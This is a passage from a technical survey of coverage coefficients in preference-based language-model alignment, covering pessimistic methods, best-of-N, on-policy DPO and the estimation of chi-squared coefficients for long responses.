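Suppose the starting model gives the bad response half of the time, but the models that supplied the data almost never do. The likelihood ratio between the trained model and the starting model can't exceed 2 for that response, so a chi-squared penalty barely discourages it, even though the data contain no evidence about it. The ratio should instead divide by the response's probability under the models that supplied the data, but that probability is often unavailable.

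Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, a method that doesn't need those probabilities. It splits the dataset into separate parts and trains a DPO-like policy on each. After an adjustment for each prompt, it gives every response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of these policies assigns it. A response on which the policies disagree therefore loses probability. PEPO samples from the result by drawing a response from one policy and accepting it with a probability that depends on the others, so prompts with more disagreement take longer to answer.

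PEPO has a proven single-policy guarantee when there are finitely many prompts and responses and the learner treats each response separately. In experiments, it improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. But disagreement between the policies is only an indirect sign of missing data. If the learner must choose between the two reward functions in the four-response example and no part of the dataset contains a rare response, all the policies may end up with the same wrong function. Their lowest probability for the rare bad response is then as high as DPO's.

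## Can any method do better, and when is good coverage not enough?

A chi-squared penalty gives regret of order ε√C*, where ε is the reward model's error on the reference policy's responses and C* is the comparator's coefficient. No method given only the reward model and its average error can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Some popular methods do worse. If preferences do not come from a reward, good coverage of the best policy may not help any method.

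### A limit on every method

Huang, Block and colleagues study a single prompt. A method may draw any number of responses from π_ref and see the score and reference probability of each. It learns about the true reward only through r̂, whose mean squared error under π_ref is at most ε². Their Proposition 2.3 takes any C* from 16 up to the largest coefficient that a policy can have on this prompt. For every method, there are then a reward model, a true reward and a comparator with a coefficient of at most C* for which

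$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac14\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*}.$$

To prove this, let r̂ score every response 0, so that the method has to settle on a policy π̂ with no hint about which responses are good. We then choose the comparator and the true reward to suit our purpose:

$$r^*(y) = \frac{\varepsilon}{D}\cdot\frac{\pi^*(y)-\hat\pi(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}, \qquad D^2 = \sum_y \frac{(\pi^*(y)-\hat\pi(y))^2}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}.$$

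This reward is high for responses that the comparator gives more often than π̂ does. Its mean square under π_ref is exactly ε², so r̂ has the required accuracy, and the regret is εD. We still need to find a comparator far enough from π̂.

If C(π̂) is above C*/8, we take π* to be π_ref. Then D² = C(π̂) − 1, which is at least C*/16 because C* is at least 16. In this case, π̂ is so far from π_ref that it may perform worse than π_ref. If C(π̂) is at most C*/8, we take π* to be a mixture of π_ref and the worst-covered policy, chosen so that C(π*) is between C*/2 and C*. Since (a − b)² is at least a²/2 − b², D² is at least C(π*)/2 − C(π̂), which is at least C*/8. In this case, π̂ is too close to π_ref and misses the better responses.

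The rewards in this proof can be negative, but adding the same constant to r* and r̂ does not affect the argument. The proof therefore also works for rewards between 0 and R if there are finitely many responses and ε is small enough.

With ε = 0.01 and C* = 25, the proposition gives a regret of at least 0.0125, while the earlier bound for a chi-squared penalty is 0.1. The proposition does not cover methods that use more information about the errors, such as the fact that the true reward depends on only a few features of a response.

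### Best-of-N needs more than a small average

Huang, Block and colleagues bound the regret of best-of-N sampling, up to constant factors, by

$$R\,\frac{C^*\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

provided that N is at least of order C* log(R/ε). The term with C*/N accounts for good responses that the draws miss. By Markov's inequality, at most a share C*/N of the comparator's responses have likelihood ratios of N or more, and losing each of them costs at most R. The other term comes from the error-transfer inequality, because best-of-N has a coefficient of at most N.

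A larger N therefore both helps and hurts. Ignoring logarithms, the best choice is N ≈ (RC*/ε)^(2/3), and the regret is then of order (RC*ε²)^(1/3). With R = 1, ε = 0.01 and C* = 25, that means about 184 draws and a regret of about 0.14, compared with 0.05 for ε√C*. The ratio between the two bounds grows with more data. Since ε shrinks like 1/√n, halving the best-of-N bound takes eight times as many labels, while halving ε√C* takes four times as many.

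A simple example shows that the ε√N term is real. Suppose a group of responses with total reference probability 1/N has a reward ε√N lower than all the others, which are equally good. The reward model scores the group slightly above the rest, so its mean squared error is about ε². Best-of-N samples at least one member of the group 63% of the time and then returns one. Its regret against a policy that avoids the group is about 0.63ε√N, or 0.2 for ε = 0.01 and N = 1,000, even though that policy has a coefficient of only 1.001.

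Huang, Block and colleagues show that no choice of N always avoids the trouble. For every N, there is a problem in which C* is at most logarithmic and the regret is of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

Best-of-N has a better guarantee when the comparator's maximum ratio C∞ is small. We can sample from the comparator by drawing from π_ref and accepting each draw with probability equal to its likelihood ratio divided by C∞. On average this accepts one draw in C∞, so the chance that all N draws are rejected is at most exp(−N/C∞). Best-of-N picks a response that scores at least as high as any that this procedure would accept. The loss from missed responses therefore falls exponentially in N instead of like 1/N, and slightly more than C∞ draws give regret of order ε√C∞, up to a logarithm. When the comparator is π_ref restricted to its good responses, C∞ equals C*, and well-tuned best-of-N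 is nearly optimal.

### Pessimism without training

InferenceTimePessimism, a method proposed by Huang, Block and colleagues, also applies a chi-squared penalty, but does so when the model answers, without changing its weights. It first draws N responses and finds the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) over the draws is 1. Each response's value of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) then estimates its likelihood ratio under the chi-squared-penalized policy. The method goes through a set of draws, accepts each with probability equal to its ratio divided by (R − λ)/β, the largest possible ratio, and returns the first response it accepts.

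The earlier four-response example shows how this method differs from best-of-N. The reference policy gives a safe response 50% of the time and a bad response 0.5% of the time, and the reward model wrongly ranks the bad response first. With β = 0.1, the method accepts every draw of the bad response, 28% of draws of the safe one, and no draws of the other two. It needs about seven draws on average and returns the bad response 3.5% of the time, the same rate as a policy trained with this penalty.

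Best-of-N returns the bad response 3.5% of the time with 7 draws, 39% with 100, and 99% with 1,000. Under InferenceTimePessimism, the rate stays at 3.5% as N grows because β, not N, controls how far the policy moves. Extra draws only improve the estimate of λ and reduce the chance that the method accepts nothing.

The regret bound has the same three terms as for training with a chi-squared penalty. With the best β, it is of order ε√C*, which no method can improve by more than a constant factor. The number of draws is of order R/β, up to a logarithmic factor, while sampling from the KL-penalized policy in the same way can take about exp(R/β) draws. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that means tens of draws instead of tens of thousands.

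Achieving the better regret takes somewhat more computation than best-of-N. With R = 1, ε = 0.01 and C* = 25, it takes about 500 draws instead of 184, ignoring constants and logarithms. Some extra computation is unavoidable, since Huang, Block and colleagues prove that any method with fewer than about 1/ε draws has a regret of order 1/N on some problem, up to logarithms, even when C* is small.

They tested both methods on the roughly 1,000 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For each problem they generated about 20,000 responses per model, then repeatedly drew subsets from them. Both methods had a budget of 8,192 draws. The table gives the relative change in accuracy, in percent, compared with a single response from the model. OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, is the smallest of the four reward models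 they tried, and ARMO-RM is the largest.

| Model | OASST, pessimism | OASST, best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.9 ± 0.9 | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 12.4 ± 0.9 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
| Phi-3-Small | 0.3 ± 0.9 | −3.1 ± 1.2 | 4.8 ± 0.8 | 5.9 ± 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.2 ± 1.8 | −12.1 ± 2.0 | 53.2 ± 1.8 | 63.7 ± 1.8 |
| Llama-3-3B | 5.2 ± 1.3 | −4.4 ± 1.9 | 29.7 ± 1.2 | 30.5 ± 1.4 |

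With OASST, best-of-N made all four models worse and pessimism did not. With ARMO-RM, best-of-N did at least as well as pessimism, and clearly better for Mistral-7B. The comparison favours pessimism because it used the best β for each case but fixed N at 8,192. A smaller N would reduce the losses from best-of-N, and Huang, Block and colleagues report that the two methods perform similarly when N is well tuned.

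They suspect that the task explains this. If an answer is either right or wrong, the natural comparator is π_ref restricted to correct answers, for which C∞ equals C*, so Best-of-N is already close to optimal. Pessimism can also be needlessly cautious. On one problem they examined closely, ARMO-RM scored the best correct response above every incorrect one, so more draws could only help. The experiment therefore shows that pessimism protects against a weak reward model and a badly chosen N, but it does not test the case where theory predicts pessimism helps most.

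### Fresh comparisons

All these methods treat the reward model's error as fixed. New labels can reduce it, and they reduce it faster when the labelled responses come from the policy being trained. Kim and colleagues analyse on-policy DPO, which repeatedly samples pairs of responses from the current policy, has them labelled, and fits the next policy to the new labels.

They aim to recover the policy that solves the KL-penalized problem under the true reward. They assume that rewards are linear in known features of a response, so an unknown weight vector θ determines this policy. They measure coverage by the smallest number K such that, in every direction, the features vary at most K times as much under the target as under the sampling policy. K never exceeds the maximum ratio, but it is not the L1 coefficient.

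Kim and colleagues prove that any method using only n labelled pairs from the starting policy has a worst-case error in θ at least proportional to √(K/n). Collecting more offline pairs reduces the error, but the bound keeps its factor of √K.

On-policy DPO changes K as it trains. Let K(r) be the worst coverage when the current policy's weights are at distance r from the target's. After a batch of n pairs, the new distance is at most proportional to √(K(r)/n). A policy closer to the target also covers it better, so the next batch is more informative. The table applies this recursion with K(r) = exp(2r), a crude upper bound that always holds. Each batch has 200 pairs, in units that absorb the remaining constants.

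| Batch | Distance before | Coverage K | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 17 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.8 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.095 | 1.2 | 0.078 |

With the same constants, 800 pairs from the starting policy would leave the distance at 0.71, and reaching 0.078 would take about 67,000 pairs. In general, an offline method needs at least about K/τ² pairs to reach a distance of τ. On-policy DPO needs about R_θ²/τ² or K log(R_θ/τ) pairs, whichever is larger, where R_θ is an upper bound on the size of θ. Its requirement therefore no longer multiplies K, which reflects poor initial coverage, by the 1/τ² needed for high precision.

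Poor initial coverage still matters, since the first batch has to be about as large as K. If the starting model almost never gives a good response, there is nothing useful to label. Kim and colleagues also assume that the labels follow the true reward. If the judge had a consistent bias, the policy would learn the judge's preferences instead. The DPO loss also has to keep using the original reference policy. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference, the effect of the reward accumulates and the policy collapses onto the highest-scoring response.

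The same paper removes K from the bound by drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to keep uncertainty about every response low. Two rounds are then enough. This would be hard to do for a language model because each prompt needs its own distribution.

### Guarantees that do not mention coverage

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, seem to contradict the limit on every method. They prove that under a chi-squared penalty, the number of samples that a learner needs does not depend on coverage at all. But they measure regret on the penalized objective,

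$$J_\beta(\pi) = J(\pi) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}),$$

and their comparator is the policy π_β that maximizes it. The penalty already limits that policy's likelihood ratios to 1 + R/β.

For chi-squared, the proof is short. Let π̂ maximize the same objective with r̂ in place of r*, and let D be the root mean square, under π_ref, of the difference between the likelihood ratios of π̂ and π_β. The objective is quadratic in these ratios, so according to r̂, π_β is worse than π̂ by at least βD²/2. By Cauchy-Schwarz, r̂ misjudges the difference between the two policies by at most εD. Therefore

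$$J_\beta(\pi_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon D - \frac{\beta}{2}D^2 \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

Since ε² shrinks like 1/n, reaching a penalized regret of g takes about 1/(βg) samples, with no coefficient in the rate. Zhao and colleagues prove the same rate for every f-divergence with a strongly convex f, meaning that f curves upward by at least some fixed amount everywhere. They also show that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

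Coverage returns as soon as we ask about the true reward without the penalty. No policy has a higher J_β than π_β, so for any comparator π*,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}(C^*-1) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The best β gives a bound of ε√(C* − 1). This is less than half the earlier bound of 2ε√C* and within a factor of four of the limit on every method, but it requires π̂ to be the best of all policies under r̂, not just the best in a restricted class. To keep the bias from the penalty below about g, β has to be about g/C*. The sample size 1/(βg) then becomes C*/g², the same rate as for matching a well-covered comparator.

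Coverage matters even when regret is measured on the KL-penalized objective. That regret is at most 1/β times the mean squared error of r̂ under some policy between π̂ and π_β. The error is known to be ε² only under π_ref, and it can be larger under another policy by a factor of the maximum ratio. Because the intermediate policy is unknown, Zhao and colleagues first lower every score until it is almost certainly below the true reward. They show that the mean squared error under the intermediate policy is then no larger than under π_β, so the data need to cover only π_β.

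They also prove that, for small g, some problems require a number of samples proportional to C∞/(βg), where C∞ is the maximum ratio of π_β. Their upper bound measures coverage differently, using the reward class, so it does not quite match this lower bound. In simulations with two possible responses, regret fell roughly as 1/n under both the KL and chi-squared penalties. Changing the reference policy shifted the results under KL but not under chi-squared.

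Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, drop the pessimistic correction and still need a number of comparisons proportional to 1/g under a KL penalty. In effect, they replace the actual coverage with the worst coverage the penalty allows, a likelihood ratio of exp(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1.

| Penalty | Learner | Data needed for a penalized regret of g |
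|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | Uses r̂ as it is | 1/(βg) ratings |
| KL | Lowers uncertain scores | (coverage of π_β)/(βg) ratings |
| KL | Uses r̂ as it is | exp(2/β)/(βg) comparisons |

The table leaves out constants and the size of the reward class. At β = 0.1, exp(2/β) is about 485 million, so the last guarantee is of little use at the penalty strengths that DPO users commonly choose. The 1/g rate in all three rows is faster than the usual 1/g², but it applies to a different and easier target.

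### Preferences without a reward

The guarantees for χPO and best-of-N suppose that each response has a true reward. Real preferences may be circular, and then there may be no response or policy that is best in this sense. Theorists instead look for a policy that no other policy beats. Let ℓ(π, π′) be twice the probability that a response from π wins against one from π′, minus 1. It is 0 for an even match and 1 if π always wins. The minimax winner is the policy π with the highest value of ℓ(π, π′) against its strongest opponent π′. The duality gap measures how far a learned policy is from this ideal:

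$$\mathrm{gap}(\hat\pi) = \max_\pi \ell(\pi,\hat\pi) - \min_\pi \ell(\hat\pi,\pi).$$

Swapping the two players only changes the sign of ℓ, so the gap is four times the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate exceeds 50%.

In Theorem 7.1, Huang and colleagues construct two problems that differ only in their preferences. Each has a minimax winner whose maximum ratio is at most 2. Yet for every learning method and every sample size n, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 on one of the problems. A gap of 1/8 corresponds to an opponent that wins 53% of the time, which is a modest loss.

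We can illustrate this kind of trouble with one prompt and three responses: a brief answer, a formal answer and a joke. The reference policy gives the brief and formal answers half the time each and never gives the joke. The win rates are as follows.

| Match | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brief against formal | 50% | 50% |
| Brief against joke | 75% | 0% |
| Formal against joke | 0% | 75% |

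No policy beats always giving the brief answer in problem 1, or always giving the formal answer in problem 2. Each of these policies has a maximum ratio of 2. But the data contain only comparisons between the brief and the formal answer, which each win half the time, so the data look the same in both problems. The safest choice is to give each of the three responses a third of the time. In problem 1, the brief answer and the joke each beat that policy 58% of the time, which gives a duality gap of 1/3. The gap is the same in problem 2, where the formal answer takes the place of the brief one.

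This cannot happen under the Bradley-Terry model, because if the brief and formal answers are evenly matched, they have equal rewards and must do equally well against the joke. With general preferences, data about the winner are not enough, because whether a policy wins also depends on the policies it is compared with.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless prove a guarantee for general preferences that requires coverage only of the reference policy. They put a KL penalty on both players, so neither can use a response that π_ref never gives. In the example, this excludes the joke, so giving the brief and formal answers equally often is a perfect solution, even though the joke would beat that mix 62.5% of the time in either problem. If π_ref gives a challenger some probability, the guarantee applies to that challenger, but the number of comparisons it requires includes a factor of exp(8/β), which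 is about 10³⁴ at β = 0.1.

Finding a minimax winner without such a penalty requires data that cover challengers too. Unilateral concentrability, which Cui and Du introduced for two-player games in 2022, requires the data to cover every match in which one side plays the winner and the other plays any policy. If the reference policy in the example gave the joke 1% of the time, about 20 of every 1,000 pairs would match the joke against another answer, which is almost always enough to tell the two problems apart.

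For a language model, covering every challenger is as unrealistic as covering every policy. Huang and colleagues show that a weaker condition, local coverage, is enough for a version of χPO that first fits a preference model and then improves a policy through self-play. Local coverage is a stronger requirement than coverage of the minimax winner, but a much weaker one than unilateral concentrability.

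## Can the coefficient be estimated for a language model?

Anyone who can compute both models' probabilities can estimate C(π) by sampling. The estimate is right on average but often useless, because a few very rare responses can account for nearly all of the coefficient and likelihood ratios become enormous for long responses.

### Two estimators

The first estimator draws m prompts from ρ and one response to each from π, then averages the likelihood ratios. The second draws the responses from π_ref and averages the squared ratios:

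$$\hat C_{\pi} = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \frac{\pi(y_i|x_i)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_i|x_i)},\quad y_i\sim\pi; \qquad \hat C_{\rm ref} = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \left(\frac{\pi(y_i|x_i)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_i|x_i)}\right)^2,\quad y_i\sim\pi_{\rm ref}.$$

Both need only each model's log-probability for a response, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. Neither needs rewards or labels. The second can reuse the responses in the preference dataset.

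Both estimators can fail badly on the earlier policy, which gives a response z 1% of the time when π_ref gives it with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The policy's coefficient is about a million. Fifty draws from π miss z about 60% of the time, and the first estimate is then 0.99. If z turns up once, the estimate is two million. The second estimator does worse, because even a million pairs would almost certainly lack z, and the estimate would then be 0.98, below the smallest value a coefficient can have. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) notes more generally that N reference responses miss a set of probability p with probability (1 − p)^N, and that more accurate weights on the observed responses do not make up for the missing ones.

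Writing w for the likelihood ratio, the variance of the first estimator is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat C_\pi) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[w^2] - C(\pi)^2}{m}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi[w^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[w^3].$$

The variance of the first estimator depends on the mean cube of the ratio under π_ref, which can be infinite even when the mean square is finite. In the earlier example of a normal target with mean 0 and variance v, the coefficient is finite for v below 2, but the first estimator has finite variance only for v below 1.5. The variance of the second estimator depends on the mean fourth power and is finite only for v below 4/3.

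Even when the variances are finite, the second estimator can need far more draws. The next table gives the number needed for a standard error of 10% when π is a standard normal shifted by μ.

| Shift μ | Coefficient | Draws from π | Draws from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 172 | 5,360 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 5,360 | 889 million |
| 3 | 8,103 | 810,000 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

High estimates are more trustworthy than low ones. By Markov's inequality, either estimator exceeds 20 times the true coefficient at most 5% of the time, so an estimate of 1,000 is good evidence that C(π) is at least 50. An estimate near 1 is weak evidence of good coverage. If 50 draws from π include no ratio above 2, then with 95% confidence at most 6% of the policy's responses have such a ratio, but those 6% could still make the coefficient arbitrarily large.

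Many training programs report an effective sample size instead. Divided by the number of responses, it tends to 1/C(π), so the inverse of this fraction also estimates the coefficient, but the estimate can never exceed the number of responses. For policies very close to π_ref, *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates χ² by the mean squared log ratio under π_ref. This approximation is accurate for a normal distribution shifted by 0.1 (0.01003 against a true 0.01005) but far too low for one shifted by 2 (8 against 53.6).

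### Growth with length

The coefficients of independent parts multiply, so a response of 500 independent tokens with a coefficient of 1.01 per token would have a total coefficient of about 145. At 1.05 per token, the total would be about 4 × 10¹⁰. For the total to stay below 10, the coefficient per token would have to be below 1.0046.

The same growth causes trouble in reinforcement learning, where developers reweight responses from one policy to train another. *VESPO* (2026) describes the variance of the whole-response ratio as growing exponentially with length, and *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) warns that a few responses may dominate each update. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) calls the whole-response objective difficult to optimize directly for similar reasons. According to *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ratios can even be too large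 to calculate stably in the usual 32-bit number format. The ratio for a 500-token response exceeds that format's limit, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, once the average log ratio per token is above 0.18. Working with logarithms prevents the overflow but does not reduce the sampling error.

Real tokens depend on the text before them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives an exact formula for this case. In the notation used here,

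$$C(\pi;x) = 1 + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot|x)}\left[\sum_t w_{<t}^2\,\chi_t^2\right],$$

where $w_{<t}$ is the likelihood ratio of the text before token t, and $\chi_t^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions for the next token. To derive it, average the squared ratio over token t alone. This multiplies $w_{<t}^2$ by $1+\chi_t^2$, and adding up the increases gives the sum.

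Because of the factor $w_{<t}^2$, disagreements count most after openings that π favours more than π_ref does. Suppose π_ref begins 1% of its responses with an apology and π begins 10% that way. After an apology, the rest of the response has a coefficient of 10, and after any other opening the policies agree. The overall coefficient is then 10.8. Multiplying the opening's coefficient by the average coefficient of the rest would give only 1.98 if the average were taken over π_ref's openings, or 3.45 if it were taken over π's. Dependence between tokens can also stop the coefficient from growing with response length. If two policies differ only in their choice of first token, the coefficient is the same for a response of any length.

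In a long response, the log ratio is a sum of many small terms. If it is roughly normal, the coefficient is about exp(2 KL). *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch* applies this approximation to single tokens and finds that the effective sample size falls to half when the mean log ratio under the sampling policy reaches −0.35. If the same limit applied to a whole response of 500 tokens, the mean log ratio could reach only −0.0007 per token. When a few tokens have very large ratios, the coefficient is higher than the normal approximation gives.

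Averaging over tokens would give much smaller numbers, but the guarantees depend on the ratio for the whole response. Labellers compare whole responses, and the reward model's error is defined for a whole response, so the error-transfer inequality has to reweight whole responses. In the version of Huang and colleagues' theorem that treats each token as a separate action, the coefficient is still the mean ratio for the whole response. With a coefficient of 4 × 10¹⁰ and a root-mean-square reward error of 0.1, the inequality bounds the mean error by 20,000. That bound is uninformative for rewards between 0 and 1, though the reward model may still be accurate on the policy's responses.

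Per-token measures are useful for monitoring, but they do not measure C(π). *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* drops the factor $w_{<t}^2$ and adds up the token divergences, which gives a more stable training penalty. For a fixed length and a finite vocabulary, pushing this sum to zero also pushes the true divergence to zero. Far from zero, the two can differ greatly. With 500 independent tokens, each with a divergence of 0.05, the sum is 25, while the true divergence is about 4 × 10¹⁰. The swift documentation page *training inference mismatch* defines a "sequence-level" chi-squared divergence using the geometric mean of the token ratios. A 500-token response with a ratio of 148 has a geometric mean of 1.01, so this divergence can stay close to zero even when coverage is poor.

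### Bounded substitutes

One remedy is to replace the coefficient with a quantity that rare responses inflate less. The table compares several such quantities, both for the policy that gives z and for the standard normal shifted by 2.

| Quantity | Policy that gives z | Shifted normal | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C(π), the mean of w | 1,000,000 | 54.6 | none |
| Smoothed, η = 0.01 | 1.97 | 16.3 | 100 |
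| Ratios clipped at 100 | 1.98 | 22.9 | 100 |
| Mean of $w^{1/4}$ | 1.99 | 1.87 | none |
| Probability left over above a ratio of 100 | 0.01 | 0.048 | 1 |

The smoothed version divides by π_ref + ηπ instead of π_ref, as Amortila and colleagues do to avoid infinite values. Huang and colleagues use it in their two-step method. They explain that without smoothing, a few prompts with huge penalties could distort the average over the sampled prompts, so the guarantee would depend on the largest likelihood ratio of any policy in the class.

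Smoothing weakens the error-transfer inequality. Suppose that reward errors are never larger than R, and write $C_\eta$ for the smoothed coefficient. Cauchy-Schwarz then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[|e|\big] \le \sqrt{C_\eta(\pi)\,\big(\varepsilon^2 + \eta R^2\big)}.$$

For the policy that gives z, with ε = 0.01 and R = 1, this bound is 0.14, while the ordinary bound is 10. But more labels reduce only ε, so at η = 0.01 the bound never drops below 0.14. For the bound to keep falling, the smoothing has to become weaker as the data improve. Smoothing limits how much missing z matters, but it doesn't make z easier to find, since 50 draws still miss it 60% of the time.

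Clipping replaces every ratio above a threshold with the threshold, so it understates the coefficient whenever it changes a ratio. The reinforcement learning library verl first limits whole-response ratios to between about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁸, then caps them at a threshold the user chooses. Huang and colleagues' code for χPO has a similar upper limit. Above it, the part of the link function that produces the chi-squared penalty stops growing, and only the logarithmic part still restrains the policy. They justify the limit by noting that the ideal policy's ratios are at most about 1 + R/β, which is normally far below the limit.

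Weaker divergences average a power of the ratio, such as $w^{1/4}$. They grow more slowly, but using them requires controlling a higher moment of the reward error than its mean square. For $w^{1/4}$, Hölder's inequality replaces ε with the fifth root of the mean fifth power of the error. If errors are at most 1, the mean square implies only that this root is at most $\varepsilon^{2/5}$, or 0.16 for ε = 0.01. Halving that part of the bound then requires 32 times as many labels, rather than four times as many.

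Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether chi-squared divergence is the right measure at all. They argue that it appears in the theory because it pairs naturally with squared reward error, and that squared error is an odd choice when labels only rank responses. Their substitute is

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[\max(0,\,w-M)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(0,\,1-M/w)\big],$$

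the part of the target's probability that remains after capping every ratio at M. Each draw from π contributes a number between 0 and 1, so sampling estimates it easily.

They prove that choosing at random among the top 1/M of N reference responses, ranked by the reward model, gives a regret of at most a constant times

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}) + M\varepsilon_{\rm rank} + \frac1N,$$

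where $\varepsilon_{\rm rank}$ is the share of reference pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, with partial penalties for ties. With M = 2, the first term is only 0.01 for a comparator that gives z. The regret here is a loss in win rate against π_ref, however, and not in expected reward. A disastrous response and a slightly worse one both count as one loss, and Sriraman and Block show that a small ranking error does not guarantee a small loss of expected reward.

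### When other models supplied the data

The denominator in C(π) has to come from the models that produced the responses, as in the earlier case of UltraFeedback. Kim and colleagues make the same substitution in their lower bound. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) separates the policy in the training loss from the distribution that generated the dataset, and its error bound depends on the dataset's coverage.

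If several models contributed known shares of the responses to each prompt, the denominator is the average of their probabilities, weighted by those shares. Computing it exactly requires every model's log-probabilities, but a single open model can be enough for an upper bound. If that model supplied 10% of the responses and π has a coefficient of 5 against it, the coefficient against the whole dataset is at most 5/0.1 = 50. When nobody can compute the data distribution's probabilities, even a large sample does not determine the coefficient in general. Chen and colleagues make this point about KL divergence and the coverage profile, except when the data comes from a teacher model whose log-probabilities are available. Sorting responses from π and from the dataset into groups and comparing how often each group occurs still gives a lower bound.

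Selection also changes the denominator. The Apertus rule keeps only the best and worst of 24 responses. Suppose for simplicity that all 24 came independently from one model and that no two scores were equal. At score rank u, between 0 and 1, the density of the selected responses relative to that model's own is $12\,(u^{23} + (1-u)^{23})$, so responses of middling quality almost disappear. Integrating the inverse of this density gives a coefficient of about 25,000 for the same model that generated the data. A reward model could still learn a good deal about middling responses from the extremes, but the coefficient does not reflect that.

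### The coefficient of an unknown policy

C(π) can be computed only for a policy whose probabilities are available. The best policy depends on the true reward, which nobody observes, so that policy's coefficient is unknown. The ideal β is hard to choose for the same reason. Replacing the true reward with a reward model gives the coefficient of the policy that scores best under the reward model, which may be a different policy.

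Tasks with checkable answers are an exception. Among policies that always answer correctly, π_ref restricted to correct answers has the smallest coefficient, which for a given prompt is one divided by π_ref's success rate. If six of 600 attempts are correct, the estimated coefficient is about 100. If all 600 fail, the success rate is below 0.5% with 95% confidence, so the coefficient is above 200 and could be far larger.

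### Measured values

There seems to be no published measurement from 2025 or 2026 of C(π) for a language model against its own preference data. Huang and colleagues report KL divergences and win rates for χPO, but no coefficients. Training libraries log related numbers. For example, verl-omni's *Rollout Correction for Diffusion Training (Experimental)* lists chi-squared divergences and an effective sample size among its metrics. These metrics compare a model in training with the policy that generates its samples, not with its preference data.

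The nearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) measured log ratios between a model's first-turn and second-turn policies on AIME24, a set of competition math problems. It calls the average for whole responses "almost vacuously large" and concludes that reweighting whole responses is infeasible. The token-level ratios also varied widely. In preliminary experiments for *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, ratios between a model and a modified sampling policy often reached verl's upper limit of e²⁰, or about 485 million. One such ratio among 1,000 responses from the sampling policy would alone raise the squared-ratio estimate above 10¹⁴.

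Published KL divergences also give lower bounds on the coefficient, because C(π) is at least exp(KL). A policy with a KL divergence of 10 from its reference policy has a coefficient of at least 22,000. If its log ratios are roughly normally distributed, the coefficient is about 485 million.
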